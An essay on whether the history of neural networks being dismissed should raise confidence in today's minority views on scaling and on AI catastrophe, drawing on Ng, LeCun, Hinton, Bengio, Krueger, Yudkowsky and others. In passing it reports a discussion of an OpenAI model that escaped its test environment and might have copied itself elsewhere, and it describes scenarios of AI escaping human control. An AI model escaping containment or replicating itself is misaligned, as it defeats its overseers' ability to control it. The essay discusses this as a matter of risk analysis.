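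This is one man's memory after some sixteen years, and it flatters him. He told a similar story in a 2022 interview with IEEE Spectrum, which Feedbagel's *Andrew Ng* reproduces. In that version, an unnamed senior person warned him that starting Google Brain would be bad for his career because progress couldn't come just from scaling up. The two accounts aren't independent, but neither is implausible. Someone could easily have believed that neural networks were the right approach and that they needed better algorithms more than bigger computers. In 2008 that may even have been the natural view for someone who had spent years trying to get deep networks to train at all.

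If Ng's memory is right, it is a problem for anyone who thinks the story teaches us to listen to the dismissed minority. Someone who followed that rule in 2008 and asked Bengio for advice would have been advised against scaling.

Ng says a graph convinced him. His colleagues Adam Coates and Honglak Lee had tested a range of models at different sizes, and each model did better as they made it larger. He presented the graph in 2010 at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which had funded Hinton's group, and calls it the main reason he pushed to start Google Brain. He advises readers to follow their convictions, "especially if you have data to support your beliefs".

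Ng has since used the same memory to support a different cause. By 2022 he was promoting small, carefully chosen datasets for industries where huge ones don't exist, and he said the reaction gave him flashbacks to the days when people dismissed scaling. He has also told TIME he is "very confident" that scaling up existing transformers won't be enough to reach human-level AI. These views don't contradict his earlier support for scaling, but his experience of being dismissed has now served as encouragement for both larger models and smaller datasets.

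### A story that fits both sides

Advocates and critics of scaling can both use the exclusion argument. An advocate can say that most experts dismiss the scaling hypothesis, and point to academic researchers like the ones Sam Altman accused of holding AI back. A critic can say that most experts dismiss the view that scaling won't be enough, and point to the companies spending billions on language models. Both can be right about the majority because they are counting different people. The rest of the argument is the same in each case, but it leads to contradictory conclusions.

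If the story raises our confidence in whoever is out of favour, it does the same for both sides, so we need some other reason to believe one over the other.

Having been right about neural networks is a reason to take someone seriously, but it can't settle the debate about scaling, because the people who were right disagree. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end as a route to human-level intelligence. According to Marcus, Hinton said in November 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". Sutskever bet on both neural networks and scaling, and now thinks something important is missing.

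The historical pattern can't settle the question either, because people can describe it in more than one way. In their 2022 essay, LeCun and Browning wrote that people had predicted the failure of deep learning before and that "it didn't pay to bet against it". Two years later, LeCun was pointing out how often dominant approaches fall. He can hold both views, since his world models are neural networks too, and he had already told VentureBeat in 2022 that he disagreed with people who thought it was just a matter of making models bigger. But whether the history of deep learning supports persistence or upheaval depends on whether the dominant approach is taken to be deep learning or the language model.

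Marcus replied to LeCun and Browning that inductive arguments from history are "notoriously weak", and that start-up valuations had also kept rising until they stopped. I think he's right, but the objection applies equally to a critic who argues that today's consensus will fall because an earlier one did.

Both sides also claim Sutton's rule about computing power, the bitter lesson. Advocates of language models cite it because these models can use vast amounts of computation. Sutton pointed out to Patel that the models also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would be "another instance of the bitter lesson". Patel asked why researchers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton answered that in practice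 starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly, because people get locked into it, though he admitted he was speculating about the reason. Later in the interview he called the bitter lesson an observation about one 70-year period that needn't hold for the next 70, which is a fair description but weakens his prediction.

### The reply from results

Advocates of scaling have a good tiebreaker, which is that their approach has measured results and its rivals have yet to produce comparable ones. Ng's graph was an early example. His later team at Baidu found that performance plotted against model size on logarithmic scales followed a straight line, and the loss curves OpenAI measured in 2020 made the relationship more precise.

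The results have also answered some of the critics' specific objections. LeCun argues that language models' mistakes pile up as tasks get more complex. In the simplest version of this argument, a model has some fixed chance e of going wrong at each step and can never recover, so its chance of completing n steps correctly is

(1 − e)^n

With a 1% chance of error per step, the model would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests models, replied in the Times interview that a system can try many options before settling on an answer. If it caught nine out of ten of its errors, the effective error rate would fall to 0.1%, and it would complete the 500-step task about 61% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but if a system can correct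 its mistakes, the objection may not establish a mathematical limit.

Marcus's examples are also out of date. In 2022 he cited a leading model that had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers and scored 50% on a hard high school mathematics exam. Language models have since done much harder mathematics, including the disproof that Altman cited at Stanford. LeCun now grants that they are very good at programming and mathematics, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). His argument is about the physical world, which he considers much harder to predict than text. He says that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions.

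The rivals have less to show so far. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher who agrees with LeCun that current technology isn't a path to true intelligence, told the Times that LeCun's newer methods are unproven. Sutskever won't describe his ideas in public, so outsiders can't assess them. Case and Danger report one of the more concrete results in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their program AlexNot, whose name is a joke about AlexNet, uses no neural networks. It scored 13.33% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. This supports hybrids, especially given the cost, but it covers only one kind of puzzle, and Case and Danger call the project a proof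 of concept.

A critic can answer that rival approaches have had less money and worse-suited chips, so we shouldn't expect comparable results yet. Hooker argues this, and Sutskever says something similar about the 1990s, when researchers with good ideas could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of evidence, but it isn't evidence that the rival approaches work. Sutskever also thinks the explanation no longer applies to a company like his. AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64, so a good idea shouldn't need the world's largest computer to show promise.

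An advocate who argues this way has given up the exclusion argument and is relying on test scores and loss curves, which a rival could beat. LeCun suggested a timeline in October 2024, saying that if current theories worked and no big obstacles appeared, we would know within six or seven years whether AI was on a good path to the intelligence of an animal.

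## How people who warn of AI catastrophe use the story

People who warn of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, have often been told that most AI researchers aren't worried. They can use the exclusion story to reply that a field that misjudged neural networks has probably misjudged the danger too, or that experts' reassurances carry no information because experts would offer them whatever the facts were. They can also appeal to expert authority themselves by citing Geoffrey Hinton, who was once neglected by his field and now says that AI could kill everyone. Anyone who tells listeners both to distrust the experts and to trust Hinton needs a way to decide which experts to trust.

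### Krueger's two encounters with conventional wisdom

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, went into AI largely because he feared it could cause extinction. His serialized memoir, *Diary of a Doomer* (Krueger, 2026), contains most of the material for an argument that the field made the same mistake twice.

In the summer of 2009 Krueger was an undergraduate doing neuroscience research in Houston. A professor gave an impromptu five-minute lecture on deep learning, ending with the conventional wisdom that neural networks "don't work". The idea of deep learning appealed to Krueger at once. In late 2012 he took Hinton's free online course and learned that the networks did work. Hinton's team had just won the ImageNet contest, and another network could write rambling text one character at a time, inventing plausible new words. Krueger had thought human-level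 AI was at least a century away, but now it seemed more like a couple of decades. He writes that he felt he had been lied to, "though I knew I hadn't".

In 2013 Krueger began a master's degree in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors. He expected that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. Mostly they hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

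The subject became harder to avoid in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that AI might far surpass people and then wipe them out. Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down such fears and told the research group's mailing list about it. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread got 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger also remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than humans and aren't superintelligent.

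This is one person's recollection, and he thinks events have proved him right, so it has the same weakness as Bengio's own memories of rejection. The more serious difficulty for the exclusion argument is that the dismissal came from Krueger's labmates, who belonged to one of the few groups that had kept working on neural networks when others rejected them. If good judgement about neural networks brought good judgement about risk, they should have been among the first to worry.

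Krueger writes in his memoir that Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun all played down the danger at the time. His explanation is that deep learning had been the underdog and had only just started to win, so considering that success might be a bad thing would have "rained on their parade." If he is right, vindication gave the pioneers a reason to play down the danger, because they now had something to protect.

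Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began speaking about loss of control at a conference panel in 2013. Krueger says people in his circle wrote Russell off as a researcher in "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had displaced. Researchers treated having backed neural networks as a qualification for talking about risk, and they dismissed Russell's warning because he hadn't.

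### How far Krueger takes the parallel

Krueger puts the two dismissals side by side and complains that people still tell each other not to believe the hype, even though deep learning has taken over the field. But he doesn't argue that an earlier generation's mistake about neural networks shows that researchers are wrong about extinction.

Krueger (2023), in the *New Scientist* article *Facing AI extinction*, writes that he once assumed researchers must have good reasons for their lack of concern, but concluded after ten years in the field that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". By 2012 several waves of hype had come to nothing. Most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks like autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers assumed the outsiders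 were ignorant.

This is more useful than a bare comparison because it suggests a common cause. Researchers who had been embarrassed by their field's promises might be slow both to believe in neural networks and to think about the consequences of success. The exclusion argument needs a link like this, which gives a reason to discount researchers who say that powerful AI is too far off to matter. The link helps less against someone who expects powerful AI soon and thinks people will be able to control it. It also fits Krueger's own lab poorly, since his labmate could easily imagine superhuman AI but hadn't considered what would follow.

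The rest of the *New Scientist* article is about the danger itself. Krueger argues that human intelligence let people outcompete other species for resources and drive many of them extinct, and that AI could do the same to humans. He also answers the objection that people will keep control by using AI as a tool. He suggests that many people would deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone. Neither argument depends on how reviewers treated neural networks.

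Krueger's testimony to Canada's parliament follows a similar pattern. He mentioned Hinton's lectures and his own discovery that nobody in the field was really thinking about extinction. He said the topic was taboo for most of his career and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. He used this history to explain why an important public discussion had been delayed by years. His case for acting now was that companies are trying to build superintelligent systems, which he expected in about five years, and that nobody knows how to control them. He also said existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

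More recently, in an online discussion of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, people disagreed about whether the model might also have copied itself elsewhere. Krueger replied that the burden of proof was on the company. Whether anyone thought this likely didn't matter, because the company had to demonstrate to a very high level of confidence that it hadn't happened. On this view, even an expert with an excellent record can't settle the matter by judging that things are probably fine. The argument requires a standard for acceptable risk, which the exclusion story can't provide.

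### Reassurance that would sound the same either way

Gwern thinks AI researchers would make the same public statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. He therefore sees those statements as no evidence either way, and calls the researchers' comments on AI risk "meaningless".

Part of his case is about the tone of people who speak in what he calls a "voice of authority". He says they insist on calm, consider only how a new idea might fail, give no numerical predictions and never say what would change their minds. He says many public statements had the same tone in the first three months of 2020, as Covid spread. But a correct reassurance can sound like that too, and people have raised plenty of false alarms about technology, so a listener can't learn much from the tone alone.

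His complaint about missing predictions is more useful. By December 2020, half a year after GPT-3, almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly which abilities models ten or a hundred times larger would have or lack. An expert who calls a danger remote and also says which result would be alarming gives listeners something to check. Gwern suggests asking confident sceptics what specific task or number would convince them, which is also a good question for people who warn of catastrophe.

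The claim that experts would say the same thing regardless is hard to test, but one can check whether what they said changed with the evidence, as it did for the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, he recalls a dinner OpenAI held to discuss the implications of GPT-2, which it had just built. He attended as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. The model went on to cause "exactly zero damage to anyone". He now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons. In his view, GPT-2 was harmless only because it wasn't capable enough to do damage, and he credits the people who said that later tools of the same kind could do harm.

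Carlini's story supports part of Gwern's complaint. His reassurance was true of GPT-2 but gave listeners almost no information about its successors, which mattered more. But he changed his mind, and so did Hinton and Bengio, who both appear in a Longview Investigations podcast episode about the months after ChatGPT's release, when the field's "godfathers" became frightened of what they had built. These reversals show that what experts say can change. A researcher who remains unworried today has at least seen respected colleagues change their minds, which wasn't true in 2014.

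Krueger's testimony suggests another reason to be careful with the older consensus. If researchers feared for their careers, the worried ones may have kept quiet, and a listener couldn't learn much from the absence of warnings. This is better than an argument from tone because somebody could investigate it, for instance by asking researchers in confidence what they believed. But it is hard to reconcile with his other claim, that almost nobody had thought about extinction, because people who hadn't considered the question had no answer to hide. Both could be true of different researchers, but his recollections don't show how many belonged to each group.

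Critics can apply the same suspicion to the people giving the warnings. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, proposes inferring the motives of each camp in the AI debate, including the "doomsayers", from the words it prefers. Guessing at motives this way is no more reliable when applied to pessimists than when Gwern applies it to optimists.

### Hinton's authority, and LeCun's

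Hinton's warnings changed the debate because, until then, people could say that few modern machine learning experts shared the concern. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI, introduces Hinton as a Nobel laureate who did much to pioneer the modern approach, and reports that he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50%. A reader who remembers the exclusion story will give this estimate more weight than Hinton's eminence alone would justify, because he was right before when nearly everyone thought he was wrong.

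*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* discusses how much the views of these pioneers should count. It begins with a friend of the author who had resisted the arguments about AI risk until he heard Hinton in May 2023. The essay gives Hinton, Bengio and LeCun credit as experienced deep learning researchers, though not as builders of the newest systems. It gives them more credit for continuing to work on neural networks when the approach was out of favor, and for being right about it.

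The essay then takes back some of the credit it gave the pioneers, who were drawn to neural networks largely because they resemble the brain. Hinton, whose father was a biologist, has said that symbolic reasoning clearly isn't at the core of biological intelligence. But the essay suggests that neural networks probably work because they can represent rich patterns, and notes that backpropagation has little in common with how brains learn. A reader objected that the pioneers imitated the brain because of what brains can do, and that brains may well depend on rich representations too. The objection seems fair, since it is reasonable to copy something that works before you can explain why it works.

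The essay answered with a detail about Hinton that matters more for risk. In 2022 he was still looking for a learning method closer to the brain's. He said in a 2023 interview that he became concerned about superintelligence during this work, because he realised that backpropagation was simply going to be better than anything inspired by the brain. So his alarm came partly from giving up an assumption that had guided him for decades, not from the intuition about neural networks that events had vindicated. That may be a point in his favour, since it shows him responding to evidence, but his record with neural networks doesn't support a conclusion he reached by a different route.

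LeCun is also a pioneer who was right about neural networks, so anyone who believes Hinton for that reason has the same reason to believe LeCun. LeCun thinks fears of extinction are ridiculous, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. In 2023 he called AI "an amplifier of human intelligence".

Hinton and Bengio are worried and LeCun is not, but this two-to-one count is weak evidence. The three worked together for years and learned from one another, so their views are hardly independent. The count would also have been different earlier. According to Krueger, all three would have said after AlexNet that the danger was exaggerated. Bengio first dismissed the fear as nonsense, then called it valid but not urgent, and later became one of the leading people warning of the danger. His record on neural networks was the same throughout, so his reasons for changing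 his mind are better evidence of whether he is right now.

The record is relevant to one step in the argument for catastrophe, the claim that neural networks can become extremely capable. People who saw that potential early deserve more attention when they talk about capability. But the argument also needs claims about what goals such systems would have, whether people could correct them, and how companies and governments would behave. Building networks that recognise photographs didn't test anyone's judgement on these questions. The essay argues for giving the pioneers more weight than most other sources, but says any individual's opinion should count for less on this subject than on most others, because nobody has a proven ability to forecast it. By that standard, the friend's views shifted too far.

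### An argument from disagreement

If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the split between the pioneers differently. Yudkowsky has been warning about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years, and Soares is his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They write that practically all the scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe, whereas the three scientists who won the Turing Award for deep learning disagree about the danger of their own creation. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that the field is immature, more like alchemy than engineering.

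A scientific field's immaturity is normally reassuring. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon, because they had to understand the bomb in detail to make one. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI is different because companies grow their systems through training and don't understand the result. They ask the reader to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs without knowing how the bombs worked. In their example, disagreement wouldn't be reassuring if two thirds of the most honoured scientists said the bombs might poison distant civilians and the rest scoffed.

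This argument doesn't require the dissenters to have been right before, so it avoids the trouble with LeCun's record. But the Manhattan Project comparison is uneven, because AI researchers disagree partly about what kind of system will exist, while the physicists would have agreed about what a war would do. Imagining devices that already explode also assumes a known kind of danger. Someone who thinks, as LeCun does, that language models will never reach human-level intelligence would not accept that the explosions are getting larger.

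Yudkowsky and Soares write that disagreement among experts fits their picture of the field better than a picture of mature engineering, but doesn't establish their thesis. They tell readers to evaluate the arguments on each side. The *New York Times* article contrasts AI with nuclear fission, pandemics and asteroids, where specialists agree that there is a risk, and suggests looking at data on what AI systems can do. In both cases the disagreement is a reason to investigate further, and it supports a wide range of probabilities better than a high probability.

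### Yudkowsky's early view of neural networks

The exclusion story is awkward for some of the first people who warned about AI, because they had little faith in neural networks themselves. In an October 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky mocked outsiders who offer neural networks whenever someone asks for a brilliant new AI idea. He wrote that the idea had been around for three decades and there was "Still no general intelligence." He returned to the subject in 2008 in "Logical or Connectionist AI?". Elsewhere he compared a network trained by backpropagation to a voodoo doll, which resembles its victim only on the surface, and wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons."

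Some of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at how neural networks were advertised. He said in 2008 that thirty years without success didn't justify any particular conclusion, and that not every old idea is bad, but he objected to people who still presented neural networks as a "new defiant revolution". He was arguing against an early argument similar to the exclusion argument, one that gave an idea credit for its rebellious image. He was right that the image proved nothing, though the networks succeeded anyway. His complaint also shows how much exclusion depended on the audience. Bengio's students saw neural networks as a career risk, while Yudkowsky saw them as what everyone outside the field already believed in.

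Gwern has defended Yudkowsky in an online discussion, saying that he never denied that neural networks could work. His main objection, according to Gwern, was that they were black boxes, far harder to make safe than a system designed to be mathematically understandable. Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Gwern and nearly everyone else in their circle who looked at neural networks. Gwern recalls how unimpressive the networks were in 2008, when even the laboratory of Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of their most enthusiastic promoters, had little better to show than networks that could read handwritten digits.

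The best evidence for this defence is Yudkowsky's 2008 paper on AI as a global risk. He wrote that neural networks had grown more powerful over decades of slow adjustment, but that users had no idea how a network made its decisions and couldn't easily find out. His "nightmare scenario" was a world with a stock of mature, powerful AI techniques that nobody could use to build a safe system without redoing decades of work. He made a similar point in a 2023 talk, describing modern AI systems as giant, inscrutable matrices of numbers.

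The defence still understates the error. Other readers of the same posts have pointed out that they don't sound like someone who expected neural networks to succeed. Yudkowsky did praise one robot that ran on a neural network, but it had about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and he liked it because the builders knew exactly how it worked. He expected general intelligence to come from a design that its makers understood, so he was wrong about the method as well as the timing. In 1988 Hans Moravec, who simply extrapolated from the growth of computing power, wrote of machines equalling humans in 40 years, and that now looks like the better forecast.

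Some critics say that Yudkowsky was wrong about the danger as well as about neural networks, because he imagined a coldly logical planner, whereas language models have absorbed human habits and biases from human writing. His defenders can answer that a system nobody understands is harder to control than the one he had in mind. They can also say that his central argument, that a very capable system with the wrong goals would be lethal, never depended on how the system was built.

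That last reply also raises a problem for Yudkowsky, who warned of catastrophe when he expected carefully designed AI and kept warning when opaque neural networks arrived instead. If experts' reassurances are empty because they would be the same whether or not scaling worked, his warnings are open to a similar charge. The sensible answer is that a general argument can apply to many kinds of AI and that people should judge it on its merits. Experts who reassure the public are entitled to give the same answer.

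It would also be inconsistent to discount today's unworried experts because their predecessors misjudged neural networks while overlooking the same misjudgement in Yudkowsky. In any case, whether people backed neural networks doesn't determine their views on risk. Hinton and LeCun both did, but only Hinton is afraid. The essay on the pioneers' authority gives two examples of people who made their names with other methods: Judea Pearl, who takes the risk seriously, and Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't. It recommends giving both less weight than the pioneers because their methods achieved less, which is much the same reasoning that led Krueger's colleagues to ignore Russell.

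### Whether the warning still comes from a dismissed minority

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members were sceptical overall that machines would rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence, or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. They did support more research into making complex systems behave predictably. At that point, people who warned of AI catastrophe were fairly described as a "dismissed minority".

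It soon became less accurate. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015) reports that few AI researchers were worried at the start of 2015, but that by the end of the year there had been a conference on AI safety, two open letters, $10 million from Elon Musk for safety research and $15 million for a new research centre. The money and events were real, but the institute campaigns on AI risk and organised some of this itself, so it had a reason to describe the year as a turning point.

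In December 2015, NIPS held a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society. Papers with "neural networks" in the title had once been more likely to be rejected by the same conference. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) describes panels on near-term effects, on when general AI might arrive, and on research priorities for making AI beneficial. Little more than a year after Bostrom's book, the people warning of catastrophe had money and a place at a leading conference, while neural network researchers in 2000 had nothing comparable.

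Krueger remembers 2016 as the start of an era of polite respect, though not of agreement. That year saw an influential paper on concrete safety problems and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference. When he told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their work on computer vision. He felt they were humouring him as though he belonged to a cult. Andrew Ng compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In its instalment on language models, *Diary of a Doomer* says the field had accepted a sanitised version of "AI safety" that left out extinction.

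In The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), though, Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said it was now possible to discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Five years later Krueger initiated the best-known statement of the concern, which the Center for AI Safety published. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other AI researchers signed its single sentence, which calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the same year, the essay on Schneier's website called the fear that AI could wipe out all life the "loudest perspective" in the debate, which makes it hard to describe the view as excluded.

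The movement's reputation has had setbacks since. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist's summary of interviews with people who warn of AI catastrophe, describes them as in a "precarious moment" after some of them moved their forecasts slightly later. One of them, Helen Toner, replied that the larger trend was toward earlier dates. She said people across AI had long expected general AI to be many decades away, and most predictions now fall between a few years and twenty.

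In September 2026, prominent AI scientists supported an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Another safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Local television stations were also explaining the idea to viewers. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) attributed it to people inside the AI industry.

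Krueger says that after language models took off, professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had came to tell him he had been right and to ask what they should do. He thinks the remaining disagreements are about how large the risk is, how soon it will arrive and what to do about it. LeCun's disagreement clearly goes further than that, and surveys of AI researchers are a better guide to the whole field than one man's conversations. But most experts no longer seem to dismiss the view that extinction from AI is a serious possibility.

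Krueger goes further than the 2023 statement by calling for people to stop building AI. The statement doesn't ask for that, and it doesn't give a probability of extinction, so somebody who thinks the chance is 1% could honestly sign it. *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports Krueger's view that slowing development won't be enough to avoid disaster. He told Canada's parliament that one way to stop would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

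Whether someone can use the exclusion argument at all depends on the claim they want to defend. The claim that the risk deserves serious attention has too much expert support to count as a dismissed idea. Most experts may well reject the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain unless development stops, but then the signatures on the 2023 statement can't count as support for it.

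## The historical record: was the dismissal a mistake at the time?

People who use the exclusion story assume that the experts of 2000 made an avoidable mistake. The later success of neural networks can't establish that, because a reasonable judgment can still turn out to be wrong. Gwern asks "Were we wrong, or just unlucky?" in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, and he puts the question to himself as well as to the field.

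The experts were right that neural networks performed poorly on most problems in 2000. They had much weaker grounds for thinking that this would always be so, and hardly any for rejecting papers for being about neural networks.

### What the doubters had seen

Many of the doubters knew neural networks well. NIPS, where having "neural networks" in a paper's title was later correlated with rejection, was named after them when it started in 1987. In Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*, the founding programme chairman recalls inviting the first two speakers to cover the engineering and biological sides of neural networks. According to Communications of the ACM, computer scientists of the mid-1990s saw them as new and exciting. The standard AI textbook gave them one of its 27 chapters. By 2000 the field had been trying them for more than a decade.

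Most people who tried to use neural networks couldn't get them to work. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only five laboratories in the world knew how to train them. If a result depends on who runs the experiment, other groups can't check it or build on it, and reviewers have good reason to be wary. Laboratories can usually fix this by publishing more, but reviewers were making it difficult for these five to publish.

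Even a success could look unimpressive. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, discusses a small network he calls Exor, which was trained to tell whether two inputs, each a one or a zero, were different. After each answer, it received a signal indicating whether it was right. A network with one layer of adjustable weights can't learn this task at all, so Exor showed that deeper networks escape a limit that Papert and Marvin Minsky had proved in 1969. Yet Exor needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn the answers for only four possible pairs of inputs, a task that would be trivial for a programmer.

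Papert asks whether we should be more impressed that the machine learned or that it learned so laboriously. He remarks that people regard a short flight as a flight but a little intelligence as stupidity, which makes early steps in AI unusually hard to judge.

By 2000 the networks also had to compete with support vector machines, which did very well on small datasets, and nearly all datasets were small. LeCun's early work on zip codes used 9,298 handwritten digits. A later standard collection had 60,000, and ImageNet has 14 million images. The computer vision researcher remembers LeCun visiting the lab and saying that a ten-layer network did as well as the fashionable methods. His hosts asked what was new about that, and he answered that there wasn't as much data. He was right that data was the problem. But defenders of any failing method can say it would do better with more data, and his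 hosts couldn't test the claim.

Support vector machines won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, but those wins are weak evidence for the doubters' view of neural networks. According to Understanding AI, Hinton's team was the first to enter a deep neural network, in 2012. The earlier winners had beaten other conventional methods, and the second barely improved on the first.

The shortage of money around 2000 was also partly due to a decline in AI as a whole. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999, and grants for all AI research became harder to get. Neural network researchers are right to remember those years as a time of neglect, but some of that neglect extended to all of AI.

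Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote on AI as Normal Technology that some people think the low interest in neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s was a fair and prudent response to the evidence. That is a reasonable view of how most researchers chose their own projects. A student in 2000 who picked support vector machines was choosing a method that worked, was easy to use and led to publications.

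### What should have made them less sure

The best evidence against the doubters was LeCun's check-reading system, which at one point read more than 10% of all the checks deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz quoted in an Understanding AI article. The system showed that neural networks could do useful work. A sceptic could reply that digits are an easy case, and attempts to extend the method to larger and more complex images had gone badly. One reader of the article, who had spent over thirty years on symbolic AI, admits to having thought that neural networks could do nothing beyond character recognition. That belief fitted the results of the time, but it was a guess about what the networks would do next.

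The standard technical objection to neural networks was weaker than it sounded. The objection was that training them isn't a convex problem, so it may end in a poor solution. A French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that for years supporters of support vector machines answered papers from the pioneer's group with this complaint. The complaint was true, but convexity guarantees only the best solution for the model you have chosen, and you may have chosen a poor model. If the best possible support vector machine gets 10% of pictures wrong and a network with a mediocre solution gets 5% wrong, the network is still the better choice.

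LeCun argued along these lines in 2007, when he said the field was suffering from an epidemic of "convexitis" and presented results in which neural networks beat support vector machines. He later made the more general argument that if experiments keep showing something a theory can't guarantee, it is the wrong theory to use.

The objection also applied to almost every neural network, whatever its results. A reviewer who treated it as decisive was therefore rejecting the topic, and no experiment in the paper could have changed the outcome. If the French pioneer remembers those exchanges correctly, this is the clearest mistake in the episode, because a reviewer could have recognised it without knowing what came later.

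Supporters of neural networks also pointed to the brain as evidence. People recognise objects with networks of neurons, so some network can do it. Gwern found this argument persuasive in 2008, but he also explains why others didn't. They objected that most artificial networks were a caricature of biology, and that a machine need not copy nature, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The web page *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* includes sceptical notes from about 2000. They treat neural networks as an interesting statistical tool, but compare the claim that they are biologically realistic to preferring cars over bicycles as models of animal movement because cars have four appendages. The notes are valuable because they were written before the outcome was known.

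The brain shows that the goal is possible, but not whether simplified units trained by backpropagation will reach it or how large a computer they would need. Its example was a good reason to keep some laboratories working on the problem, but it gave little reason to expect results soon.

In 1998, Hans Moravec forecast that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. A reviewer who believed him could still have rejected a neural network paper in 2000, since the machines the method needed were more than ten years away. But that reviewer could not have concluded that neural networks had already been fairly tested. Anyone who took the forecast seriously should have expected the early failures and planned to reassess the method later.

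However, the forecast covered only computing power, and somebody still had to show that neural networks would turn that power into better results. Gwern says he is usually willing to follow a trend on a graph to a surprising conclusion, but he can't remember any graph of neural networks' performance from those years. To him, appeals to brain-equivalent computers arriving by 2010 or 2030 sounded "more like wishful thinking than good science".

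The people who made such forecasts also got some things wrong. In an online discussion, Gwern calls Moravec's record pretty good but says he played down the importance of training, overestimated progress in robotics and tended to expect things too early. Gwern thinks Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, came closest on timing. By Gwern's account, half of Legg's confidence came from projections of computing power and the other half from discoveries in neuroscience that later AI systems hardly used. A sceptic who examined Legg's reasons one by one would have been right to reject some of them.

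### The hardware explanation

Sara Hooker's essay "The Hardware Lottery" gives the fullest explanation of why good ideas produced bad results for so long. Hooker compares success in computer science to the happiness of Tolstoy's families, which a single deficiency is enough to prevent. Most of the algorithms that neural networks needed existed by 1989, but researchers lacked a machine that could do many simple calculations at the same time.

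Hooker cites a collection of essays from the early 1980s, co-edited by Hinton, which argued that neural networks needed massively parallel computers. Several groups then tried to build specialised machines. Most of the machines that worked were suited to the logic programs of symbolic AI. Some chips designed for neural networks were promising, but they required custom manufacturing and had no consumer market to pay for it. Meanwhile, ordinary processors improved so quickly that a specialised design could soon lose its advantage. Hooker thinks AI researchers behaved rationally when they treated hardware as something to work around.

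The lack of good software made things worse. She writes that no programming language clearly suited neural networks until Matlab appeared in 1992, and that decent tools for building them only began to appear in the 2000s.

In 2009 researchers used graphics chips to train neural networks up to 70 times faster than before, according to Cardon and colleagues. Hooker cites a 2012 experiment in which Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Understanding AI estimates that graphics chips made training AlexNet hundreds of times faster. If the factor was 200, a week of training on graphics chips would have taken almost four years even on the ordinary processors of 2012.

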